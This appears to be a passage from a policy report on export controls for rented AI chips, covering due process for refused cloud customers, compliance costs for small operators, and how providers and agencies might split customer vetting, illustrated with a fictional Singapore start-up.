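The US Constitution guarantees due process, which usually means notice and a chance to be heard before the government takes away someone's liberty or property. It binds the government, not private companies. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), the Supreme Court held that nursing homes did not have to give patients due process before moving them to cheaper care, although the state regulated the homes heavily and paid most of the bills. The patients would have had to show that the state compelled or strongly encouraged the decision. A cloud provider that follows export rules and assesses a customer's risk itself is in a similar position to the nursing homes.

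If a government official pressures a provider to refuse a customer, the customer may have a legal claim, but mostly against the official. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association accused a New York financial regulator of pressing insurers to drop it because of its support for gun rights. It alleged that she had told executives at Lloyd's, an insurance market, that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that such coercion, if proved, would violate the First Amendment. An appeals court ruled in 2025 that she was still immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

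Renting chips is not obviously speech, so a cloud customer would more likely have to rely on due process. Payday lenders made a due process claim when they accused federal bank regulators of pressing banks to close their accounts. A federal judge let the claim proceed in 2015, and the lenders settled with one of the regulators in 2019.

In either kind of case, the customer has to show that the pressure led to its refusal. The plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), who objected that federal officials had pressed social media companies to remove posts, could not show this because the companies also had their own reasons for removing them. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue for an order against the officials. A cloud provider always has its own reasons to refuse a customer with unclear owners, and if an official also warned the provider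 privately, the customer would probably never find out.

An official may not need to threaten a data center operator, because a warning alone can give the operator knowledge under export law. The customer could argue that such a warning is effectively an order, though no court seems to have ruled on this.

### Rules that require an explanation

The 2024 proposal would have required each provider's identification program to include some form of redress for customers whose identity the provider could not verify or whose information had been compromised. It left the details to the provider, set no deadline, and gave customers no right to an outside review. Because the proposal is dormant, American providers have no such duty.

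Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied fully since February 2024, a hosting service that suspends or ends a customer's account because of something the customer stored must send the customer a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts, the law or contract term that the customer broke, any use of automated software in the decision, and how to object. The act's preamble lists cloud computing and web hosting as examples of hosting, so the duty probably covers companies that rent out servers with storage. Whether it covers the rental of processing power alone is less clear.

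The duty applies only if the provider objects to the stored information because it is illegal or breaks the provider's terms. A provider must give an explanation to a Lyon film company that loses its server over pirated films, but not to a Lyon AI start-up that loses access to 500 chips because the provider suspects a hidden Chinese owner. The act also gives users of online platforms, such as social networks, the right to complain within the company and then take the dispute to an outside body, but cloud infrastructure generally does not count as an online platform.

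### Getting off a government list

A company on the Entity List can ask the End-User Review Committee in writing to remove it, which requires a unanimous vote. The regulations provide no further appeal within the department. The committee normally has 30 days to vote once the chair circulates a proposal, but it can agree to wait, and it may spend months questioning the company first.

BIS does not publish how many companies apply to leave the Entity List, so outsiders cannot calculate a success rate. In October 2024, BIS removed Sandvine, a Canadian maker of internet monitoring equipment, after the company changed its ownership and promised to leave dozens of countries. BIS had listed it eight months earlier for helping Egypt's government censor the web. In January 2025, when the US government wanted closer cooperation with India, BIS removed three Indian nuclear research and mining organizations,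 at least one of which had been listed for more than 25 years. A company listed by mistake has no misconduct to correct, and may not have a friendly government to argue for its removal.

A refused customer has little recourse in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from the usual lawsuits claiming that an agency acted unreasonably. Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang, therefore had to argue that BIS had no power to put it on the Entity List over human rights abuses. In 2022, a federal appeals court refused to block the listing.

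A comparison with the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies shows why the exemption matters. The department added the phone maker Xiaomi in January 2021, partly because the Chinese government had given its founder an award. Xiaomi sued under ordinary administrative law, and a judge blocked the listing two months later because the evidence was weak. The department dropped Xiaomi from the list in May. Such lawsuits often fail, and the drone maker DJI lost one in 2025, but Xiaomi could at least make the department defend its evidence.

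Companies and people under Treasury sanctions can also petition for removal. The Treasury says it usually sends its first questions within 90 days, but it has no deadline for a decision. It can consider new evidence or a promise to change, such as selling a stake, and must give its decision in writing. A petitioner who loses can sue, although judges rarely overrule the Treasury on national security. The Bureau of Industry and Security drew on these procedures in designing the special measures in the 2024 proposal.

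The Treasury says it removes hundreds of names a year from its sanctions lists. That figure doesn't show how likely a petition is to succeed, because many removals follow a death or a change of policy. In June 2025, for example, the Treasury removed 518 names in one day when President Trump ended most sanctions on Syria.

If BIS plans to refuse a license instead of listing the customer, it must explain why to the applicant, who has 20 days to respond and can appeal within 45 days of a final decision. But the applicant is usually the chip seller or data center, and the customer that wanted the chips then has to rely on that company to contest the refusal.

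### Seeing the evidence

*Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) is the leading American case on what the government must show a company. Ralls, a Delaware company with two Chinese owners, had bought four wind farm projects near a Navy training area in Oregon. President Obama ordered it to sell them after a review by CFIUS, the committee that examines foreign investments. The federal appeals court in Washington held that Ralls had a right to be told of the decision, to see the unclassified evidence behind it and to reply. Ralls had no right to see the classified evidence, and the court did not review whether the projects were dangerous.

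Ralls had these rights because it already owned property in the United States. A company that has rented 1,000 chips in Virginia for two years could claim that its contract is property too, but one that has only applied for an account would have a much weaker claim. Even a company with these rights can see only the unclassified evidence. If the whole case against it rests on a classified intercepted message, it may see only press cuttings and company records.

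Cases about the no-fly list, which bars people from boarding planes, deal with secret evidence more directly. Until 2015 the government would neither confirm nor deny that someone was on the list. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal judge in Oregon ruled that this violated due process, because travelers could not rebut reasons they had not been told. The government then began telling American citizens and residents whether they were on the list and giving them unclassified summaries of its reasons when it thought it could. In 2019 an appeals court accepted that the government could withhold some of its reasons to protect national security.

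An FBI agent put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the no-fly list in 2004 by filling in a form incorrectly. She sued in 2006, and the agent discovered his mistake only when he had to testify in 2013. The next year, a judge ordered the government to correct its records. A cloud provider's employee could make a similar mistake with two companies called Cedar, and no court would order the employee to check the form.

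Agencies can also try to avoid a ruling by taking the person who complains off the list. The government removed Yonas Fikre from the no-fly list in 2016 and argued that this made his lawsuit moot. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously let the lawsuit continue, because officials had not shown that they wouldn't put him back on the list for the same reasons.

### Foreign companies

Most companies the export rules target have no such rights. In 1999, the appeals court that later decided *Ralls* held that a foreign organization without property or presence in the United States has no constitutional rights there. Two years later, it held that an Iranian opposition group with an office and a bank account in Washington did have such rights, and that officials had to show it their unclassified evidence.

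A Malaysian company that rents chips from a Malaysian data center therefore has no constitutional claim against BIS, even if BIS has confused it with someone else. A Chinese company with servers in Virginia could argue that its contract and data give it a presence in the United States, but courts have not settled how much presence is enough. Ibrahim could sue from Malaysia because she had lived in California for four years.

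European courts are more open to foreigners. Anyone the EU sanctions, wherever they live, can ask its General Court to annul the decision. Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank, won such a case in 2013 because the EU had not supported its accusations with enough evidence. Nayara could challenge its listing this way, though a case usually takes a year or more.

### How easily a customer can escape a mistake

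A provider's mistaken refusal applies only to its own service, so the customer can try a competitor. Suppose each provider has a 30 percent chance of wrongly refusing a particular harmless company. If providers decide independently, the chance that five in a row refuse it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent. If they all buy their risk scores from the same screening company, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the chance that all five refuse could be close to 30 percent.

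A front company that is refused can also apply to other providers. If each of five providers independently recognizes it 90 percent of the time, the chance that all five refuse it is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, so it gets its chips in about two cases out of five. Providers could close this gap by sharing refusals, but that would also make it harder for a harmless company that has been refused to find another provider.

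A listing leaves no such gap, but the company knows who made the decision and where to send its objection.

| Decision | What the customer learns | Formal remedy | Can it go elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own refusal | That it was refused; reasons depend on the contract | Provider's appeal process if there is one, then arbitration or court | Usually |
| Entity List | A public notice with a short reason | Removal request, which needs a unanimous vote | Rarely, for advanced chips |
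| Treasury sanctions | A public notice with a short reason | Petition, then a lawsuit | Not to an American provider |
| "Is informed" letter | Often nothing, because it goes to the seller | The seller can apply for a license and appeal a refusal | To sellers without a letter |
| Secret warning to providers | Nothing | None in practice | Only to providers without the warning |

A secret warning can leave the customer worse off than a public listing. If an agency warns the twenty largest providers, the customer loses access to most of the market for large clusters but has no public decision to challenge. The provider might not be allowed to explain its refusal, much as banks are forbidden to reveal suspicious activity reports. A provider that received the warning secondhand may not know whether the agency still believes it.

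### A minimum procedure

A few requirements would correct many mistakes without opening secret files to everyone. They could apply to customers who rent, or want to rent, more than a few hundred advanced chips:

1. The provider tells the customer in writing that it has refused or ended the service, and whether the reason is identity, ownership, payment or conduct.
2. The customer has ten working days to reply. An existing customer keeps the chips it already has during that time but cannot rent more. Providers can still cut off an active attack at once.
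3. Somebody who did not make the decision, and whose pay does not depend on sales, reviews the reply within 30 days.
4. Every refusal notice includes the address of an independent office whose staff have security clearances. The office checks whether a government warning played a part and whether it concerned the right company.
5. Warnings to providers expire after a year unless the agency renews them.

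The notice would weaken security somewhat, because a front company that learns it was refused over its ownership can hide that ownership better next time. Naming only a broad category of reason limits this risk, and the refusal itself has already alerted the company.

Giving the customer time to reply carries more risk. In ten working days, or two weeks, a front company with 2,000 H100s could perform about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU threshold. That could be enough to adapt a finished model, but would add little to a frontier training run. If officials can show that even two weeks would be dangerous, they could order an immediate suspension and let the customer reply afterwards.

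If every refusal notice includes the office's address, the address does not reveal which refusals followed a warning. If providers refused 400 large customers a year, 20 of them because of warnings, an innocent customer could infer only a one-in-twenty chance that officials suspected it. An actual front company could guess better because it knows what it is hiding, but the office would not confirm the guess.

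The office could clear up a confusion between two companies by comparing registration numbers, without telling the customer anything secret. A dispute about the evidence is harder to resolve. Britain uses special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the secret evidence and argue for the person affected, but who generally can't discuss it with that person afterwards. An advocate could point out that the case rests on one informant, but would need the agency's agreement to ask the company whether it had recently dismissed an employee with a grudge.

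## What the checks cost and who bears the cost

Refusal notices and independent reviews would add to what providers already spend on checking customers. The most detailed official estimate of that spending is in the 2024 proposal, in which the Department of Commerce expected American providers to pay between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year in total. That range is too wide to be much use, but the department priced each task separately, which shows which tasks cost a small provider as much as a large one.

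### Commerce's estimate for the 2024 proposal

Commerce counted only staff time. It valued an operations manager's hour at $118 and a lawyer's at $157, double the average wages, to allow for benefits and overhead. The table shows the costs for a single provider under Commerce's assumptions.

| Task | Low estimate | High estimate | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the rule | $1,806 | $1,806 | Once |
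| Writing an identification program | $9,440 | $9,440 | Once |
| Checking new foreign accounts | $3,894 | $38,940 | Every year |
| Updating the program | $4,872 | $39,624 | Every year |
| Certifying it to Commerce | $1,729 | $3,617 | Every year |
| Explaining the rule to foreign resellers | $15,730 | $15,730 | Once, if it has any |
| Handling reports from resellers and on AI training | $4,084 | $11,000 | Every year, if needed |

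A provider without resellers or reportable customers would pay about $22,000 in the first year on the low figures. One with both would pay about $120,000 on the high figures.

The total cost estimates depend mostly on guesses about the number of providers and accounts. At the low end, 20 providers each open 100 foreign accounts a year, or 2,000 across the American industry. Amazon alone probably opens more than that in a week. At the high end, 1,837 companies each open 1,000, although most are probably telecommunications resellers with no cloud business. The low total is almost certainly too low, and the high total includes a lot of spending by companies the rule would not affect.

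Commerce estimated that identifying each customer, verifying the identity and keeping the record would take 20 minutes, or $39. That may be more than enough for an individual with a passport but far too little for a company with owners in three countries. Commerce also estimated that a report on a foreign customer's AI training would take 20 minutes on average, although the report also had to describe the customer's security.

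The estimate has no line for identity-checking software or secure storage. It covers only accounts subject to the rule, so it seems to leave out the work of establishing that other customers are American. It also leaves out customers' time, and it omits the cost to foreign resellers of writing their own programs because that would fall on foreign companies.

In 2021, commenters told the Bureau of Industry and Security that compliance would be expensive, and some warned that the threat of special measures would drive foreign customers to foreign providers. In 2024, the trade associations again objected mainly to burdens the table leaves out, such as legal uncertainty and money diverted from security work. Commerce could not put a dollar value on the benefits because it did not know how many attacks the rule would prevent.

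The agency expected its own costs to be tiny compared with those of providers. It estimated a total of $409,200 for two employees to spend ten hours each on each of 500 notifications, at $102.30 an hour. Those inputs give $1,023,000, and the published total matches four hours per employee instead. Under either figure, providers would do nearly all the work, as one would expect when officials receive certifications rather than customer records.

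### Why small operators pay more

Some of these tasks cost the same however many customers a provider has. By Commerce's low estimates, updating and certifying a program costs $6,601 a year. Including the $39 check, the cost per account is about $105 for a provider with 100 new accounts, $46 with 1,000, and barely above $39 with a million. A provider with a million new accounts would also have software do most of the checking, but a small provider may not be able to justify buying it.

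A provider that has to judge risk as well as verify identity needs a larger budget than Commerce allowed for. Suppose its program costs $400,000 a year, which at Commerce's hourly rates would pay for a full-time manager and a half-time lawyer. That is 4 percent of revenue for a neocloud earning $10 million and 0.004 percent for a provider earning $10 billion. If the neocloud's profit is 10 percent of revenue, the program would take 40 percent of that profit.

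The large provider would actually spend much more than $400,000 on its program, since it has more customers, operates in more countries and reviews more doubtful cases. Compliance costs also rise with size at banks. The 19 large banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey employed more than 14,000 people on anti-money-laundering work in 2017 and spent about $2.4 billion on it, or roughly $126 million each. But costs rise more slowly than size. A 2020 GAO report on 11 banks found that complying with the Bank Secrecy Act cost about 2 percent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest and less than 1 percent at each of the three largest.

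Eleven banks are too few to generalize from, but a larger survey found a similar pattern. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis reported in 2016 that community banks with assets below $100 million spent 8.7 percent of their non-interest expenses on compliance, against 2.9 percent at those with $1 billion to $10 billion. These figures cover all banking rules, and banks face many more rules than cloud companies do. The figures support the claim that compliance costs small firms proportionally more, but they can't be used to estimate a percentage for neoclouds.

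Neoclouds vary widely in size. CoreWeave, one of the largest, reported revenue of about $1.9 billion for 2024 and had 881 employees at the end of that year, according to the filing for its 2025 stock market listing. The $400,000 program would cost it about 0.02 percent of revenue. Most of the 209 companies in the ClusterMAX survey are private and much smaller, and few publish their revenue, let alone the size of their compliance staff. An operator with 15 employees probably has no compliance officer, so the work would fall to a founder or an outside law firm.

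A small operator can rarely pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, even though that cost takes up a larger share of its budget than of Amazon's. If the going price for an H100 is $2 an hour, it can't charge $2.08 to cover the checks. Its owners bear the cost, or it leaves the market. It may also decide that skipping the checks is cheaper than the expected penalty.

### The cost of the November 2026 rule

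Early commentary on BIS's remote-access rule describes the compliance work but doesn't estimate its cost. According to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), operators can expect to answer questions such as who ultimately benefits from the computing, where the customer's parent has its headquarters and whether an intermediary is involved. They have to answer these again for every customer. Other questions concern the operator's own systems, such as whether its sites are connected and whether a use has changed since the chips were installed. An operator with 30 customers needs much the same monitoring to answer them as one with 3,000. Both also have to read the rule, which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes as a 132-page manual.

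Each chip seller has to collect its own proof, so a data center that buys from four suppliers may have to describe the same customer checks four times, perhaps on different forms. Foreign server makers share the burden. Export rules often exempt foreign products that contain only a small proportion of American parts, but Morrison Foerster says this exemption does not apply here.

For operators with Chinese customers, lost rent could cost more than paperwork. Suppose an operator outside the five countries with special license requirements rents 1,000 H100s to Chinese companies at $2 an hour. Without a license, it can rent them at most 757 and stay below the threshold. Renting out the other 243 brings in about $4.3 million a year, more than ten times the $400,000 program. If demand for chips is strong, the operator will find other customers within weeks and lose little. But if the Chinese companies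 had chosen it because few others would serve them, the loss could last.

### One central unit or thirty programs

The main financial argument for having a government agency judge customers' risk is that it would avoid duplicated work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 providers each spend $400,000 a year on an assessment program. Together they have 20,000 customers, who use an average of 2.5 providers each, and a single check costs $50. A central unit would need $3 million a year and would check each customer once.

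| | 30 operators judge | One central unit judges |
|---|---|---|
| Running the programs | $12.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Checking customers | $2.5 million | $1.0 million |
| Total | $14.5 million | $4.0 million |

The central unit saves $10.5 million, of which $1.5 million comes from not checking the same customer repeatedly. The other $9 million comes from replacing 30 programs with one, so the result depends on whether those programs would disappear.

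Operators would still have some costs under a central arrangement, because they would have to collect customers' details, put them in a standard format, send them securely and act on the answers. In the GAO's sample, verifying identities made up a little under 30 percent of banks' compliance costs. If each operator kept half of its program, at a cost of $200,000, the central arrangement would cost $10 million and save $4.5 million. If each still had to spend $350,000, there would be no saving.

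Providers would also keep checking large customers for their own reasons. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for a year owes about $17.5 million, and a sensible company looks into a borrower before extending that much credit. Providers will therefore examine ownership and sources of money under any arrangement, so part of the $12 million is unavoidable.

An agency would also have to learn the work. At the hourly rate Commerce used for its own staff, $3 million pays for about 14 people. They would need to understand 30 companies' records, and anyone who can do that could probably earn more at one of those companies. The cost might be well above $3 million in the first few years, though it should fall as the staff gain experience.

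The cost of mistakes is harder to estimate, but it could easily exceed the savings on staff. If the unit wrongly refused six more customers a year than the operators would have, each worth $2 million in margin as in the earlier example, the industry would lose $12 million. The unit might instead wrongly refuse fewer, since it could see intelligence that settled doubtful cases. Nobody has the data to say which is more likely.

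A central unit can also stop working. The federal government shut down for 43 days in October and November 2025. If a shutdown closed the unit for that long and the 20,000 checks were spread evenly over the year, about 2,400 checks would be delayed, and no operator could accept those customers until the unit reopened. A break-in at the unit would also expose all 30 operators' customers at once.

Duplicate checks are partly useful because a second check can catch fronts that the first missed. Suppose 20 of the 20,000 customers are fronts and a single check catches 90 percent of them, missing two. A second, independent check of every customer costs another $1 million and would catch 1.8 of those two on average, or about $560,000 for each extra front. That may be worth paying to stop a front from training models for a foreign military, but not to stop one from running a shopping site. The second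 check helps only if a provider that spots a front warns the others.

If the 30 operators run separate programs, each pays about the same regardless of its size, whereas a government can fund a central unit through fees proportional to revenue. If the operators together earned $20 billion, a $4 million budget would be 0.02 percent of revenue, and the neocloud earning $10 million would pay $2,000. It would still have to pay to collect and send the data.

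### Relief for small operators

According to Slack, Duffy and colleagues in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, the Commerce Department asked in 2024 whether small businesses would find it harder to develop a know-your-customer program. The department could not say how many small cloud providers there were, although 99 percent of the telecommunications resellers in its upper estimate had 500 or fewer employees. It considered excluding small companies but decided against it because hackers could use even a small provider to attack the wider network.

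That reasoning is sound for hackers, who could rent the few servers they need from an exempt operator. Commerce offered only limited relief. A company that only resells another provider's service could adopt that provider's program, which would save it most of the $9,440 cost of writing one but not the cost of checking its customers. A provider could also seek an exemption by running an abuse-prevention program, but that also has fixed costs.

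An exemption makes more sense for export controls, because barred companies need many chips. At $2 an hour, an operator earning $10 million a year from H100s has about 570 of them, with a combined TPP of about 9 million. It could rent them all to a Chinese company without reaching BIS's threshold of 12 million, as long as its data centers are not linked to anyone else's. Under the November rule, the smallest operators therefore already avoid a license requirement in most countries, though sellers still have to ask them about their customers. This effect weakens as chips improve, because it takes fewer chips to reach the threshold.

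Exempting small customers instead of small operators would save less than it appears to. If only 1,000 of the 20,000 customers in the example rented enough chips to need a check, the checks would cost $125,000 instead of $2.5 million. But the 30 programs would still cost $12 million unless operators could simplify them. An operator with five large customers could probably manage with a checklist and a few hours of a lawyer's time.

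Governments can also take over some of the fixed work. The Commerce Department runs a free search tool, the Consolidated Screening List, that combines its lists with those of the State and Treasury Departments. A small operator can check a name there in seconds, but cannot use it to find out who owns a company that is on none of the lists. A reliable register of owners would help much more, but the United States moved away from one in March 2025, when FinCEN exempted all American companies from reporting their owners.

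More time would help too, since a fast-growing neocloud that cannot afford the $400,000 program at $10 million in revenue can afford it at $50 million, when it would cost 0.8 percent of revenue. Regulators could ask a small operator only to screen names and record each customer's parent company, then add the full program once the operator passes a certain size. BIS allowed little time in November, releasing the rule for public inspection on the 16th and putting it into force on the 19th, with exceptions of 90 days for existing services and 30 days for shipments already on their way.

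Risky customers would probably move to whichever operators had lighter duties, as Chinese demand for advanced chips moved to data centers in Southeast Asia after the export controls. Splitting work across small operators would be harder. A company that wanted 3,000 H100s would need six operators with 570 each, and could not easily train one large model across them, though it could run a finished model that way.

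A front company could also set up its own exempt operator. This is a strong reason to base any exemption on an operator's current chip count rather than its latest annual accounts. Megaspeed grew so fast in 2024 that an exemption based on the previous year's size might have covered it during most of that growth.

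## One customer under three divisions of the work

Nearly every published proposal has providers verify their customers. The proposals disagree about how much an agency should then see, who should make the final decision, and whom the law should punish for a mistake.

### Who proposes what

Egan and Heim would have the government define high-risk customers in advance and have providers apply the definition. Officials would set a threshold in total operations and review it regularly. Providers would track each customer's total, with warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and cut off anyone who reached it without passing the checks. They would report customers who matched a high-risk profile, and the regulator could order them to pause or end a service. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases because most customers use far more or far less computing power than the threshold.

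Egan and Heim don't want the regulator to rely entirely on providers, which will understand the technology better than a new government unit will. Officials could spot-check customers themselves and pay rewards to employees who report violations. Microsoft called for customer checks in 2023, and Egan and Heim treat this as goodwill to build on. But Microsoft can also afford the checks more easily than its smaller competitors can.

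Other researchers would rely more on official lists. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, written while President Biden's AI order was in force, recommends monitoring computing use below the threshold and extending restrictions beyond Entity List companies only once the risks from new models become significant. Until then, a provider would mostly have to check whether a customer is on the list.

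*Closing the Remote Access Loop* argues that cloud providers should verify their customers and report the information to federal authorities. A visiting fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published it in *Issues in Science and Technology* in spring 2026. Its main example is Shenzhen University, which used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips through Amazon's cloud. The public learned of this only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. The article responds to the objection that such reporting would be mass surveillance by arguing that officials would not see customers' content and that banks already do something similar. But banks report large cash transactions and suspicious customers, not their whole customer lists, so the comparison supports a narrower duty than the one proposed.

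The Remote Access Security Act would put more of the risk on providers, since BIS could impose civil and criminal penalties on those that broke its rules, including in the United States. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, expects providers to do most of the vetting anyway, because BIS is already struggling to enforce its hardware controls. Tan suggests audits when a customer passes a compute threshold, and BIS review of license applications only for clusters large enough to train frontier models. Six months later, BIS's November rule set a far lower threshold.

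Others would put the duty on whoever sells the chips. A National Law Review article on BIS's 2025 guidance noted that the guidance made sellers investigate cloud companies when they saw red flags, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule had given cloud companies some of that work. The November 2026 rule gives work to both. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose customer checks as part of a system that could halt all training above a set amount of compute. A limit that applied to everyone would greatly reduce the need to decide which customers were dangerous.

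In the 2024 consultation, neither the main cloud trade associations nor the Center for Democracy & Technology proposed that an agency judge ordinary customers. Of these proposals, the think-tank fellow's comes closest to having an agency judge customers from raw data, but it still leaves verification to providers.

### The customer

Larch is a fictional four-month-old company in Singapore. It asks to rent 1,000 Nvidia B200s in a Japanese data center from an American neocloud for three months. Its two Singaporean founders own 70 percent of the company. A Singapore investment company, whose parent is an electronics maker in Shenzhen, owns the other 30 percent. A trading company with no stake in Larch will pay the bills.

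At $4 per chip per hour, the contract is worth about $8.6 million, of which perhaps $2 million is margin. The chips have a combined TPP of 36 million, three times BIS's threshold for restricted-country companies. At 40 percent utilization, they could perform about 7 × 10²⁴ operations in three months, roughly a third of the usual estimate for GPT-4's training compute. Larch would therefore not trigger even the first warning under Egan and Heim's proposal.

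The ownership tests also produce different results. Under FinCEN's 25 percent test, a provider would identify whoever controls the Shenzhen parent. BIS's 50 percent rule would not cover Larch even if the rule were in force and the parent were on the Entity List. The headquarters test probably doesn't cover Larch either, unless the Shenzhen parent controls it in some other way.

The most important question is whom Larch will use the chips for. BIS's rule also covers access through an intermediary, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, so Larch's provider would need a license if Larch were renting for its Shenzhen shareholder. Nothing in the file settles whether it is. BIS guidance advises companies to check whether a new customer was founded after October 2022, when the chip controls began, but many honest start-ups were also founded after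 that date.

### Three ways to decide

The following comparison assumes that Congress has authorized any data transfers, and the processing times are guesses.

If the neocloud decides alone, it first notices that the payer's name on the bank transfer doesn't match the contract. The Singapore company register leads it to the investment company, and a few more days of searching lead it to Shenzhen. Tracing the owners further could be hard, since the law firm Parker Poe (2026) warns that Chinese law may prevent companies from obtaining the ownership data. But the neocloud can ask Larch why someone else is paying and who will use the trained model. It could decide in about a week and reconsider later if large amounts of data started flowing to Shenzhen.

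Suppose the neocloud puts the chance that Larch is a front at 20 percent, and the penalty is $50 million, as in the earlier example. If the government catches one front in ten, the expected penalty is only $1 million, so the neocloud accepts Larch. If the government caught every front, the expected penalty would be $10 million, and the neocloud would refuse.

If an agency decides from raw data, the neocloud sends Larch's file without an assessment, along with records of all its other customers. The agency might find that the trading company also pays the bills of five other new companies at other providers, which no single provider could see. It can also search classified reports for the Shenzhen parent. But in the earlier cost example, 14 officials handled 20,000 customers a year, or about 80 minutes per customer. Software would have to clear most customers, with less information about them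 than the neocloud's staff have.

An official who wanted an explanation of the payments would have to write to Larch and wait, so the decision might take a month or more. If the neocloud kept the chips idle for Larch, a 30-day wait would cost it $2.9 million in rent, more than its margin on the whole contract. The official loses nothing by refusing, and would probably refuse if Larch's answer left any doubt.

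In the split arrangement, the neocloud must refer any customer that wants more than 500 advanced chips if it cannot explain the customer's payer, or if an owner with at least 25 percent has a parent company in a restricted country. The neocloud questions Larch for a week, then sends the agency one file that includes the answers. The agency has ten working days to decide. If providers refer one customer in twenty, the 14 officials have more than three working days for each case.

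The law must also specify what happens if the agency misses its deadline. Accepting the customer automatically lets front companies through when there is a backlog, while refusing it automatically gives officials no reason to hurry. One compromise is to let Larch start with 333 chips and add the rest unless the agency objects by the deadline. Those 333 chips stay just below BIS's threshold if the data center has no other restricted-country customers.

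The weak point is the neocloud's interest in keeping Larch as a customer. It could accept a thin explanation for the payments, or write the file to make Larch look harmless. It has less room to do this with ownership, because applying the 25 percent test doesn't require judgment.

| | Provider decides | Agency decides from raw data | Provider filters, agency decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who notices the payer | Provider, within days | Agency, which also sees whom else it pays for | Provider, then agency |
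| Who notices the Shenzhen parent | Provider, if registers show it | Agency, with intelligence about it | Provider, then agency with intelligence |
| Time | About a week | A month or more | About three weeks, with 333 chips after the first |
| Likely error | Accepting a front if enforcement is weak, refusing a harmless company if it is strict | Refusing or delaying a harmless company | Provider fails to refer a front, or agency refuses a doubtful but harmless company |
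| Data that leaves the provider | A description of its checks, for its chip supplier | Records of all customers | Larch's file |
| Whom Larch can challenge | Practically nobody, but it can apply elsewhere | Agency, if the law gives foreign companies that right | Agency on the same condition, and the provider over errors in the file |

### Changing one fact

Suppose first that the payer is the research foundation of a Singapore university, and Larch is a spin-off that designs proteins. The neocloud can settle the payment question by calling the university. Letting the neocloud decide alone works best in this case, provided the law punishes only careless providers. Under strict liability, it might still refuse Larch because of the Shenzhen shareholder. Under the split arrangement, Larch would probably also be accepted, but the neocloud would have to refer it to the agency because of its ownership.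 During the agency's ten working days, Larch would lose the use of 667 chips, or about 10 percent of the chip-hours it ordered. The agency working from raw data might also clear Larch if an official recognized the foundation's name, but Larch's grant could run out while it waited.

Suppose the trading company is again the payer, and an American agency has intercepted messages in which a Chinese military institute gives orders to Larch's founders. A neocloud assessing the customer alone could not know this and might accept Larch. The agency would refuse Larch under either of the other arrangements, but the split arrangement is better because only one file leaves the provider.

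A more careful front company would pay its own bills and have no shareholder with a parent in Shenzhen, so the neocloud would have no reason to refer it. Only the agency with raw data would catch it. The split arrangement could close this gap by comparing the registration numbers of all customers with more than 500 chips against the agency's secret list, for example with private set intersection.

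The agency might also let a known front company keep its access. Tan argues that Chinese companies' use of American clouds may give intelligence services a view of those companies' progress in AI, though the value of that view is uncertain. A provider cannot weigh that benefit against the risk, so the government would have to decide.

Finally, suppose that nobody has intercepted anything, and Larch rents 250 chips from each of four providers. Each order has a TPP of 9 million, below BIS's threshold, and is too small for a provider to refer. Larch would look like four ordinary customers if providers acted alone, and also under the split arrangement. The agency with raw data does best, since it would see 1,000 chips under one registration number.

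Providers could exchange information to find such orders, as Egan and Heim suggest. The split arrangement could instead require providers to report monthly chip counts, under coded registration numbers, for every customer with at least 100 chips. Larch could evade both measures by ordering through four separate companies. The agency might still notice that the same trading company paid for all four, but only if it received payment records, which are more sensitive than chip counts.

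Officials who found the orders would probably still have to stop them with "is informed" letters, because BIS adds up computing power only across linked data centers.
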